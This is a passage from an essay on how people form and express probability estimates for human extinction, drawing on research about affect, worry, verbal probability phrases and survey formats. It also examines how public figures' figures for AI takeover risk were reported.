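Efendić also found weak statistical evidence that recalling deaths made people feel worse and that feeling worse raised their estimates. If this is right, memory and feeling are two steps in one process. Someone who remembers an uncle's heart attack gains an example and feels sad at the same time, and both may raise their estimate.

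### Fear that leaves choices unchanged

Other researchers tried to change people's willingness to take risks by frightening them, usually with a brief exercise called priming. In 2015 Alain Cohn and colleagues reported that financial professionals who had just imagined a stock market crash took fewer risks with money than those who had imagined a boom, and they attributed the difference to fear. Later studies with students found little or no effect.

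Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people. Participants imagined a crash or a boom, described a time when they had lost or won money, or memorised words from a story about caution or adventure. They then chose how much of a notional $200 to invest, with a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times the stake and a 50% chance of losing it.

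In the first experiment, imagining a crash did not frighten people, and the amounts invested didn't differ reliably between groups. Alempaki and colleagues therefore made the exercises more personal. In two of the later experiments, the exercises raised fear by half to three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale and made people feel worse in general, but those people still invested about as much as everyone else. People who felt better tended to take more risk, but fear in particular did not seem to drive people's choices.

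These failures are only limited evidence about stated probabilities, because the task measured risk preference, which is a person's willingness to accept a gamble, whatever they believe the odds to be. Two people may agree that a mountain route kills one climber in a hundred, and only one of them will climb it. In the main version of the task, participants could see from a picture of coloured balls that the chance of winning was 50%, so fear could make them less willing to bet but could not change their estimate of the odds.

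In another version of the task, participants weren't told the proportions and had to guess the share of winning balls, which is much closer to stating a probability. In the first experiment, people who had imagined a crash guessed about the same share as people who had imagined a boom. But the exercise didn't frighten anyone in that experiment, so the result can't show whether fear affects such guesses.

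The failures are a bigger problem for the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, because a gamble with known odds should be a good place to see emotion change behaviour on its own. But a slight increase in fear before a bet worth a few real dollars is very different from terror, and the fear was about a stock market crash or an old loss, not the bet itself.

### A danger with no cases to recall

People cannot estimate the probability of human extinction by counting cases from their own lives, because there are none, so they have to base their estimates on something else.

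People may rely on feeling when memory doesn't help them judge a risk. In Pachur and colleagues' studies, recalled deaths favoured one cause over the other in fewer than a third of the pairs, so the students often needed another basis for their choice. Of the several models the researchers compared, one in which people first consult recalled deaths, then turn to dread if recall doesn't help, best described 35% of the students. A model that adds the two together best described another 32%. If people use dread when they have no helpful memories, their answers about extinction, which no one can recall, should be especially open to its influence.

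Efendić's experiment doesn't support the idea that people rely on dread when they can't recall any deaths. Even when people couldn't recall a single death, the unpleasant pictures had no detectable effect on their estimates. This is a weak objection because the pictures changed people's feelings so little, but it leaves the idea resting on a model fitted to one group of students.

People could also draw on films, novels and news reports in place of personal memories. Many have watched machines or nuclear missiles destroy civilisation dozens of times on screen, but research on ordinary causes of death suggests that such exposure does not raise people's estimates. The students in Pachur and colleagues' second study could recall an average of 126 flood deaths from the media, more than for any other cause. Yet their median estimate for Switzerland was 15 flood deaths a year, compared with 500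 for road accidents. They seem to have known that most floods in the news happen elsewhere.

Pachur (2024) found the same thing on a larger scale in *The perception of dramatic risks*, which reanalysed the data of Lichtenstein and colleagues together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, dramatic causes made up a far larger share of the deaths reported in the media than of actual deaths. But people overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones only in the original American data, and the three studies together gave moderate evidence that no such difference exists. The consistent predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths they knew of in their own social circles.

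Pachur concludes that people take account of where their examples come from and discount the unrepresentative ones. It is less clear whether they would do so for extinction. The students could ignore films about floods because they had better information, including their own experience of living in Switzerland, but someone asked about an AI catastrophe has no such experience. People may also find it easier to discount an example when they can trace its source. Someone who pictures a robot army probably knows which film it came from, but a vague expectation that clever machines turn on their makers, absorbed from many stories, is harder to identify as fiction.

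The availability heuristic applies to events that are easy to imagine as well as to events that are easy to remember. A person who reads a detailed account of how AI might seize power can picture each step, and may give a higher probability even if the account doesn't frighten them. Part of the increase could be reasonable, if the account contained a good argument that the person hadn't considered. The rest would come from vivid details, which don't make the scenario more likely.

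The same process can produce numbers that are too low. Someone who can't picture how software could kill eight billion people may answer "0.1%" because nothing comes to mind, which can look like calm. A chess beginner can't picture how a grandmaster will win either, but should still expect to lose. People's answers may also depend on which real cases they recall. The many past predictions of doom that came to nothing suggest a low number, while Hiroshima and extinct species suggest a higher one.

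People can therefore state a high or low probability of extinction for reasons other than how afraid they are. A frightening film provides an image, may make an argument, and leaves the viewer in a worse mood, and any or all of these could raise the viewer's estimate. Johnson and Tversky's test can separate the effect of mood from the other two. If a film about AI raised only the viewer's estimate for AI, the image, the argument or a specific fear of AI could be responsible. If it also raised the estimate for an asteroid strike, mood would be the more likely cause.

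## Are worry and judged probability the same thing?

Experiments that alter people's mood test whether feelings can change a probability estimate. More simply, psychologists have also asked people how worried they are about something and how likely they think it is, then checked whether the two answers are correlated.

A weak correlation between worry and stated probability would be more informative than a strong one, because all four accounts of a stated 10% allow for a strong one. If the substitution account is right, almost everyone who gives a high number should be worried, and vice versa. If there are many exceptions, the number must reflect something besides worry.

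### Two ratings of one hazard

Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between how much people worried and how much risk they perceived. The correlation was weak both for worry in general and for worry about the specific hazard whose risk people were rating. Later researchers group his study with others in which the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4. At a correlation of 0.3, differences in worry account for only about 9% of the variation in perceived risk.

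Sjöberg's explanation is that rating a risk calls for a more intellectual judgement, while worry is mainly an emotional reaction. He also found that the relationship between risk ratings and worry differed between groups of people, so the weak overall correlation could hide some people whose ratings follow their worry closely.

Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, found a much closer connection. They sent a questionnaire to 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, and put a similar one online for 150 other people. It asked how probable various risks were, how bad they were, how much they worried the respondent, and how much priority the respondent and the government should give to reducing them. People who wanted more action than others did so mostly because they were more worried, and their worry depended largely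 on the probabilities they gave. Worry and probability also largely explained why the same person wanted more action on some risks than on others. Baron and colleagues found much the same in a second study, of 91 people.

They describe probability as affecting worry, which fits the reaction account. But the answers came from one questionnaire, so worry could equally have raised the probabilities. Worry also had other sources. People worried more about a risk if they believed experts understood it, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the "unknown" factor in the psychometric studies.

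The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sjöberg's respondents rated "risk", while Baron and colleagues asked for probabilities. Baron and colleagues also compared each person's average answers across many risks, which cancels out much of the noise in single answers. Some people may also choose high numbers on every scale, which would raise both their average worry and their average probability.

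The strength of the link may also depend on the hazard and the timing. *Risk Perceptions and Psychological Effects During the Italian COVID-19 Emergency* reports a correlation of 0.48 between concern about the threat to health and its judged likelihood. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing*, people who thought infection more probable worried very slightly less, once the researchers controlled for other perceptions, such as how much the epidemic affected them. The researchers suspect that people who had already caught the virus or heard a lot about it had got used to it.

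### Thinking, fearing and feeling vulnerable

Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, divide risk perception into three parts: deliberative (a reasoned judgement of probability), affective (fear or worry), and experiential (a gut sense of being vulnerable). They use brain tumours as an example. Most people would agree that they are very unlikely to get one, but some are afraid of it anyway, and some can easily imagine the diagnosis and feel vulnerable to it.

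Their full questionnaire has 18 questions. One asks for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the respondent will develop a disease such as cancer. Others ask how worried they are about developing it and how easily they can imagine developing it. If people treated the probability question as another way of asking about worry, a statistical model with a single underlying attitude should explain the answers about as well as a model with three parts.

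Diaz, Schneller and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring the psychometric properties of a tripartite model of risk perception (TRIRISK)*, with 704 residents of New York State who answered the questions about cancer and about respiratory illness. The single-attitude model fitted clearly worse than the three-part model for both illnesses, but the three-part model fitted well only after the researchers allowed for extra connections between particular questions. According to *Assessment tools for disease risk perception in chronic patients*, the questionnaire also separates the three parts less well for cancer and diabetes than for heart disease. So the evidence that people distinguish likelihood from worry is stronger than the evidence that risk perception has exactly three parts.

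Ferrer and colleagues used a shorter version, with one question for each part, in their 2018 study. They asked 94 people recruited online to rate 32 health problems, ranging from head lice and a banana allergy to a serious heart attack. Participants also rated how severe each condition would be. Finally, they imagined they could guarantee that some of the conditions would never happen to them, and chose which to rule out first.

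| Part | What people rated | Correlation with physical severity | Correlation with priority for ruling it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | How likely they were to get the condition | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Affective | How fearful they were of getting it | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Experiential | How vulnerable they felt to it | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Judged likelihood and fear correlated at 0.29, close to the typical figure in earlier research on health. Fear rose with the severity of a condition, but judged likelihood fell slightly, presumably because people know that runny noses are more common than heart attacks. Someone can therefore fear a condition because it would be terrible and still think it improbable.

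A correlation of 0.29 understates how closely the two answers are related, because answers to single questions are unreliable. Ferrer and colleagues asked another 116 people about six conditions twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between a person's earlier and later answers averaged 0.71 for likelihood and 0.66 for fear. With answers this noisy, even two questions that measured the same thing would have a correlation of only about 0.7. When the researchers analyzed each condition separately, to remove the effect of differences in severity between conditions, the correlations between likelihood and fear ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. The highest of these show considerable overlap, but they are still lower than the substitution account requires, at least for ordinary illnesses.

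### What people act on

People's behaviour can help check what they say they believe. For a study published in 2007, Weinstein, Kwitel and McCaul interviewed 428 students and staff at three universities in the autumn, before that year's flu vaccine was available, and again early the next year to find out who had been vaccinated. Of the measures of risk, two questions about feeling at risk and feeling vulnerable best predicted vaccination, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.30 for four questions that asked people to estimate the probability of catching flu, and 0.25 for two that asked whether they agreed with statements about the probability.

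Feeling at risk is different from worry. In the study of 32 health problems, the sense of being vulnerable correlated at 0.66 with judged likelihood and only 0.44 with fear. A person who says "I feel I'm going to catch flu this winter" may be reporting a credence, and more accurately than they could with a number. If so, probability questions give weaker predictions because people are bad at putting their beliefs into figures, and worry need not be distorting those figures. Alternatively, the feeling may drive behaviour whatever the person believes, as "Risk as Feelings" holds. The study can't separate these explanations, so we can't conclude that people act on worry and ignore their own estimates.

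Judged likelihood predicts behaviour to some extent. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) combined 34 vaccination studies, with almost 16,000 adults, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between how likely people thought they were to fall ill and whether they were vaccinated. The average correlation between how severe they thought the illness would be and whether they were vaccinated was 0.16.

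Worry seems to matter more in other settings. Psychologist Marie Helweg-Larsen found that worry about COVID-19 was a better predictor than perceived risk of whether Americans took precautions, according to Dickinson College's *Dickinson Professor and Alumnae Examine What Drives COVID-19 Preventative Behaviors*. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found that when people didn't know the exact probability of a loss, worry affected how much they would pay for insurance much more than their own probability estimates did. Making the loss a thousand times more probable had almost no effect on that amount.

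Judged likelihood also had almost no relationship with which of the 32 health problems people most wanted to rule out. When Ferrer and colleagues considered all three parts of risk perception together, they found that people gave lower priority to conditions they thought more likely. They suggest that people keen to protect themselves may correctly see their own risk as lower. A simpler explanation is that the likely conditions were mild. Once the analysis included severity and differences in personality, the negative relationship shrank by almost three quarters and the effect of fear fell by nearly half. Some of the apparent effect of fear is therefore probably people's reasonable wish to avoid the worst illnesses.

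### Five per cent and thirty per cent

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies that asked 2,147 people in the United States and China directly about extinction. The median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%. When asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become the very highest priority, people gave a median answer of around 30%. They thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but they saw it as one of several important problems.

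Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today could take the 5% seriously and still hold both views consistently. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Spread over the rest of the century, that is a little over 5 million a year, roughly half the number that cancer causes now. At 30%, it would be over 30 million a year. Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation, however, and someone who also counts the generations who would never be born should want to prevent extinction at a much lower probability.

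The gap between 5% and 30% shows that the typical American who gives 5% isn't using the number to say that this should come before everything else, so it would be a mistake to read the figure as alarm. The gap doesn't refute the substitution account, because a respondent who wrote "5%" to mean "a bit worried" could write "30%" to mean "worried enough to put this first".

There is also reason to doubt that public priorities would change if estimates rose to 30%. People were predicting their own reactions, and in the studies of insurance and illness, probability influenced what people wanted much less than such predictions would suggest. Coleman and colleagues also found that giving people reasons did little to change how important they considered extinction compared with other problems.

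### Concern about AI and the chance of extinction

Pollsters sometimes treat worry and probability as the same thing. In 2010 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies asked its readers how worried they were that humans would become extinct in the next 100 years, then presented the results as assessments of likelihood (IEET 2010). About 40% chose an answer that called extinction improbable but impossible to rule out, and 21% chose "very worried". A reader who thought extinction improbable but was very worried about it had to choose between these two answers.

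Later surveys about AI have asked about worry and probability separately, but often of different people. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about several possible causes of human extinction. According to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 46% were concerned or very concerned about AI. The research organisation Rethink Priorities instead asked Americans for a probability. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, report that the median answer in that survey was about a 15% chance that AI causes extinction before 2100, and the most common answer was about 1%.

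These results are compatible with almost any relationship between worry and probability. Perhaps the 46% who were concerned would all have given probabilities above 15%, and the rest would have given lower ones. Or people who would say "1%" and people who would say "40%" may have been equally likely to be concerned. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions and publish how their answers are related.

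The 15% is also three times the median estimate that Coleman and colleagues found for extinction from all causes over about the same period. It is inconsistent to think AI is more likely to end humanity than all causes combined, since those include AI. The surveys had different samples and questions, so any given respondent may not have made this mistake. But naming AI may have helped people picture how extinction could happen, which could raise their estimates without making them more worried.

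People seem less likely to name AI as a cause of human extinction when they have to think of causes themselves. Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI. Climate change came to mind for 58% and nuclear or similar weapons for 42%. When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023, 17% picked AI. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find the idea plausible only once someone raises it, or may leave it out for fear of looking silly.

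If the first explanation is right, many people who give a substantial probability when asked can't have been worrying about it much beforehand, since worry involves returning to a thought repeatedly. They would have come up with the number after a few seconds' thought about an unfamiliar question. The number could still reflect a quick good or bad feeling about AI, which is affect rather than worry. The comparison is rough because the 15% came from Americans and the 9% from Britons, and because a person can worry about AI while thinking three other dangers are more likely to kill everyone.

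Questions about concern are also ambiguous, because a person's concern about AI extinction may largely reflect a general unease about AI. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey of 403 American adults in October 2025 about 16 possible problems with AI, including plagiarism, job losses, weaponised drones and superintelligence. People who were concerned about one problem tended to be concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, which is higher than the usual correlation between worry about an illness and its judged likelihood. The correlation between concerns is probably due in part to people answering every question on the same scale.

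Before they saw the list, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so most of them probably had lesser harms in mind.

Of the 16 problems, people were least concerned that AI systems might suffer. Travis M. points out that they may have thought this unlikely, or thought it wouldn't matter if it happened. Low concern about extinction could also have several explanations. A respondent may think AI is harmless, expect the danger to come after their lifetime, or see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent.

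In May 2025, ORI, an American research institute, began *The End of the World*, a project that aims to examine how both thoughts and feelings relate to the public's views of extinction, using nationally representative surveys and experiments. ORI calls the existing research on the subject "scanty".

### High numbers without worry

Some people expect the end of the world without dreading it. A third of Americans believe it will come within their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. Some of them mean human extinction, but Billet, one of the researchers, said in an interview quoted by LatestLY that others mean a transformation of civilisation, "sometimes leading to a utopia". Someone who expects a utopia may be certain of the end and look forward to it.

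A respondent who gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction but reports little worry is a harder case, since few people would welcome extinction. If both answers are honest, the 20% can't reflect how worried the respondent is. The substitution account fails for that respondent, and it would fail in general if a large share of respondents with high estimates were equally calm.

Even after such a finding, the respondent's estimate could still be distorted. Fear may have raised it years ago and then faded, as it may have done in Beijing, while the estimate stayed high. Or the estimate may reflect disapproval of AI companies rather than worry. To rule out the second possibility, a survey would need to ask how much people like or dislike AI as well as how worried they are.

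Low numbers raise the same problem in reverse. Someone may answer "1%", the most common reply in the Rethink Priorities survey, because they feel calm. But a worried parent could give the same answer, since a 1% chance that their children will be killed is enough to keep a person awake at night.

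## What do "ten percent" and "high risk" convey to a listener?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the sentence for Forbes Australia without a number, so readers had to guess whether "high" meant 5% or 80%. This is difficult because listeners can take phrases like "high risk" and "small chance" to indicate how bad the outcome would be and what the speaker thinks people should do about it, as well as how likely it is.

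### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

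Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. Kent warned readers that an "unlikely" event still had a considerable chance of happening. If analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely to shoot down an American spy plane, they meant there was about a one in four chance that he would.

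Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets", because they thought a writer could convey only a general idea. They wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" and "distinctly possible". Kent objected that writers who use these expressions imply odds they have no evidence to support. He wanted to keep the word "possible", without modifiers, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to plan for them. The table never became official. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other phrases.

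Such disagreements can be harmful. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe how the American joint chiefs of staff gave the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a roughly 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something better.

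### Listeners who hear no number at all

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, measured how much people differ in interpreting two of the most common probability words. In an online experiment with 601 people, some read that a company's stock was "likely" to rise substantially and others that it was "unlikely" to. When asked to turn the word into a percentage, those who read "likely" gave an average of 63%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so answers of 45% and 80% were both unremarkable. Those who read "unlikely" gave an average of 48%, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

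Collins and Mandel weren't sure how to explain the strange average of 48% for "unlikely", but a later experiment partly explains it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, asked 1,202 people to imagine a crisis that threatened 1,000 civilians. Participants first saw the phrases that NATO analysts use, in most cases with the official ranges, such as 10% to 40% for "unlikely" and 60% to 90% for "likely". They then read an analyst's forecast in words, numbers or both, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

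Among people who read only the words, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Many had answered exactly 50%, which people often use to mean "I don't know". About 11% of the words-only group gave 50% as their best estimate and as both the lowest and highest values the analyst could have meant, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. When Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered 50%, the medians fell within NATO's ranges. Some listeners apparently don't convert "likely" into a quantity, although they surely take some meaning from it.

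People who read both the word and the range did no better than people who read only the range. So when speakers say "a high risk, around 50%", the words "a high risk" probably don't make the probability any clearer.

### The same word for rain and for assault

People also attach different numbers to the same phrase depending on the event. According to Mellers and colleagues, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds greater to most people than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. They cite a 1990 study by Elke Weber and Denis Hilton, who found that the severity of an event affects the number people attach to a phrase. Tact may partly explain this. A patient whose doctor calls cancer "possible" may suspect the doctor of softening bad news and adjust the figure upwards, but has no such reason to adjust a forecast of drizzle.

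How common an event is also matters. A listener who hears that extinction is "possible" may infer a higher number because nothing could be worse, or a lower one because it has never happened. Mandel and Irwin found no difference between forecasts that half the civilians would survive and forecasts that half would die, but both describe the same outcome, so the result has little bearing on severity.

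People use the word "risk" for severity as well as probability. Someone who calls AI takeover a "high risk" could mean that it is probable, or that it is far too probable for something so bad.

### Small chances and unlikely events

The Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun studied another property of these phrases, called directionality. Some phrases draw attention to the possibility that an event will happen, and others to the possibility that it won't. Collins and Mandel give the example of one guest who says there is "some chance" of coming to an event and another who says it is "doubtful". Both phrases suggest a low probability, but the host is more likely to prepare for the first guest.

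Two people who both put the probability that AI will kill everyone at 5% could describe it differently, and a listener might well think they disagreed. "There is a small chance that AI will kill everyone" leads naturally to "so we should be careful", while "It is unlikely that AI will kill everyone" leads to "so there is no need to panic".

Teigen and Brun found that percentages, even low ones, also tend to draw attention to the possibility that the event will happen. A 10% chance of human extinction therefore sounds like a warning. But 10% also falls within Kent's range for "almost certainly not" (2% to 12%) and is the bottom of NATO's range for "unlikely". An analyst using Kent's table could report the same forecast as "AI will almost certainly not kill everyone".

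Collins and Mandel tested how direction affects what a forecast conveys. A financial adviser told some participants that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 25% chance" of doing so, and told others that it was "likely" to or had "about a 75% chance". Participants rated how clearly the adviser had conveyed the probability and, separately, a recommendation about investing, although the adviser never gave one. Words conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers did the reverse. The 25% forecast was especially ambiguous as advice, perhaps because a one in four chance of a large profit can sound attractive.

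Participants then learned what had happened to the stock. After a low forecast, they found the adviser who had given a number more credible if the stock rose, but preferred the one who had said "unlikely" if it did not. The wording made no difference when the forecast was high. Collins and Mandel found that the measured accuracy of the forecast had practically no relationship with the adviser's credibility once they accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out well.

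The same habit among listeners could hurt people who warn of a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity is still here at the deadline, many listeners may decide that the warning was wrong, even though someone who says 10% expects humanity to survive. The experiments used only one scenario, about making money, and Collins and Mandel acknowledge that forecasts about human lives might produce different results. They advise experts to give a forecast as a number and to argue for a recommendation separately.

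### "High", "low" and "more than 10%"

Christiano did attach numbers to his words, although many people will have heard only the words. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that he found it hard to say what a "high risk" was, but called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He described the risk over the next six to 12 months as "meaningful" and "material". A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he called the risk over the same period "pretty severe". When asked for a figure, he said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He had thus used three adjectives for a probability of very roughly 10%. Listeners who heard only one of them could easily have guessed 2% from "meaningful" or could have guessed 40% from "pretty severe".

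Other people's accounts of what Christiano said added to the confusion. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned the comparison with 1% into a single figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gave "more than 10%", Christiano's answer for a world in which developers don't slow down much.

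Wells' subtitle went further, with "AI will probably kill most of us". In the opening lecture, Christiano had said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" if AI took over. Suppose "reasonably likely" means 60% and the chance of takeover is 50%. The chance that AI takes over and many people die is then 30%, which is too low for "probably", and "many" need not mean "most". Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most of them would die. That is frightening to hear, but it could be true even if the chance were well under 50%, since an AI accident would only have to be more likely than any other single cause of death, such as heart disease.

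Evan Hubinger's statement contained a number and a word that gave opposite impressions of the risk. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept the number as Hubinger gave it. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than". The omission matters less than it seems to, because "more than 10%" only sets a minimum, and Hubinger could have said it while believing 11% or 60%.

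Hubinger applied the word "low" only to current AI systems. It is even harder to interpret than "high". For an event as severe as extinction, one person might use it for one in a million and another for 1%, even though a 1% risk of crashing would ground every airliner in the world. A company that calls a risk "low" is also likely to reassure people who would want to know more if they heard "about 1%".

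Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to the number instead, arguing that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will mistake it for an expert estimate. The percentage may contribute less to this impression than Gold supposes. Collins and Mandel describe experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in which people found forecasters who used numbers no more credible than those who used words, until they learned the outcome. Hubinger's job title probably does more to suggest expertise, and would do so even if Hubinger had said "low".

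### Is 10% a number or a phrase?

People sometimes use numbers purely for emphasis. Someone who is "a thousand percent sure" isn't reporting a probability, because no probability exceeds 100%. A round 10% could be a real estimate, but it could also just mean "take this seriously". A 10% chance of extinction is high enough to call for a response, and a speaker can cite it without seeming to predict that extinction will happen.

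A phrase can still express a credence, as "probably" does. Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" reads as a statement about order of magnitude. If he was comparing ratios, it would be true of any credence above about 3%, which is roughly three times 1% and a third of 10%. His answer is vague, but it rules out 0.1%, and a listener who learned that this was his credence could fairly say he had misled them.

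By contrast, a person who says "AI terrifies me" expresses an emotion without saying how likely a catastrophe is, and would not have misled anyone if their credence turned out to be 0.1%. "Take this seriously" is advice, which a calm person can give. Finding that someone uses "10%" to mean "take this seriously" would therefore not show that they are worried.

Mellers and colleagues describe a way to test how much information a person's numbers contain. In forecasting tournaments funded by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events. Researchers later rounded each forecast to one of seven values, as if the forecaster had chosen from seven phrases, and rescored it. The average error rose by only 0.5% for untrained forecasters, but by 6% or 10% for superforecasters, depending on how the researchers divided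 up the scale. Seven phrases would therefore have kept nearly all the information in the untrained forecasters' numbers but lost some of the information in the superforecasters' numbers.

Researchers can't run this test on extinction forecasts, but they could run it on the same people's forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known, such as AI systems' benchmark scores. If rounding an AI researcher's other forecasts made them no less accurate, there would be little reason to treat that person's 10% chance of extinction as different from 7% or 15%.

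A listener can also check whether a number fits with the person's other numbers. Christiano told Patel that, if developers don't slow down, there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year, and a chance of takeover significantly above 10%. If takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that superintelligence arriving that soon would lead to takeover well over 30% of the time. This fits his remark that humans would "quite likely" lose control during such rapid progress. The fit is only weak evidence that he didn't choose a figure just to sound serious, because many other figures would have fitted too, and he may have worked out one number from another.

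Another test would be to ask half of a group for the probability that AI will kill everyone by 2100, and the other half for the probability that it won't. If people are reporting credences, an average of 10% in the first group should go with about 90% in the second. People who use 10% as a warning may be reluctant to say there is a 90% chance of being fine, because it sounds reassuring, and may say 75% instead. But the two averages could also fail to add up to 100% if the second question made people think of different things.

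Researchers could test whether a stated probability is advice or emotion by asking for it both in public and on an anonymous form that no policymaker or journalist will read. The number should change if the person says "10%" to make others act, because they have less reason to say it on the form, but not if they say it out of fear, because they are just as frightened when filling it in.

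## How much does the number depend on the form of the answer?

Surveys can ask for the probability of human extinction as a percentage, as odds such as "1 in 1,000", or as a choice among several options. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same group in two of these forms, the typical answer changed by a factor of 750,000. If people had a definite credence about extinction and simply reported it, their answers would be the same in every form.

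### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. For comparison, it surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%.

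The researchers then gave the same group a new form. It began with ten events whose probabilities are known, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times smaller |
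|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

That is a drop from 400 million expected deaths to about 530. On the second form, the typical graduate rated human extinction by 2100 as 50 times less likely than a given person's death by lightning.

However, the estimates for AI hardly changed relative to those for all causes. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes on the first form and half of it on the second. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but the result suggests that people lowered their estimates for all the dangers by a similar proportion.

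### Anchors at both ends

People's estimates tend to drift towards numbers they have just seen or have in mind, which psychologists call anchoring. A request for a percentage brings to mind the whole numbers from 1 to 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write a number near the bottom of that range, such as 1 or 5. Few people would think to write 0.0000067%, which is about 1 in 15 million.

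Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). As Karger recalls, a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, then gave about 15%.

The ten examples may have pulled answers in the other direction. Someone who has just read about newborns and presidents has an idea of what number to give a very unlikely event. When the institute later repeated the exercise without the smallest probabilities on the list, several people picked the lowest number that was left. Karger thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may be trying to tell the researchers that the risk is very low. In the second case, they are using the number to mean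 "very low", and its size depends on which numbers are on the list.

Anchors have more influence on people who have little idea of the right answer, and Karger suspects that many people can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. So an example can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate. But lightning is a useful comparison for bee stings because both kill a few people every year. Nothing on the institute's list resembles human extinction, so people could learn from the examples what small probabilities mean and still not know which one to give for extinction.

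The institute's second form introduced "1 in X" and the examples together, so we can't tell from the results which of them lowered the answers. A researcher could find out by randomly assigning people to four groups, two answering in percentages and two answering as "1 in X". For each format, one group would see examples of ordinary events, such as rolling a five with a die, and the other would see examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, written as 0.0003% for the group that answers in percentages.

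| What the group sees | Answers if only the percentage format matters | Answers if only the tiny examples matter |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, ordinary examples | Higher | Higher |
| Percentages, tiny examples | Higher | Lower |
| "1 in X", ordinary examples | Lower | Higher |
| "1 in X", tiny examples | Lower | Lower |

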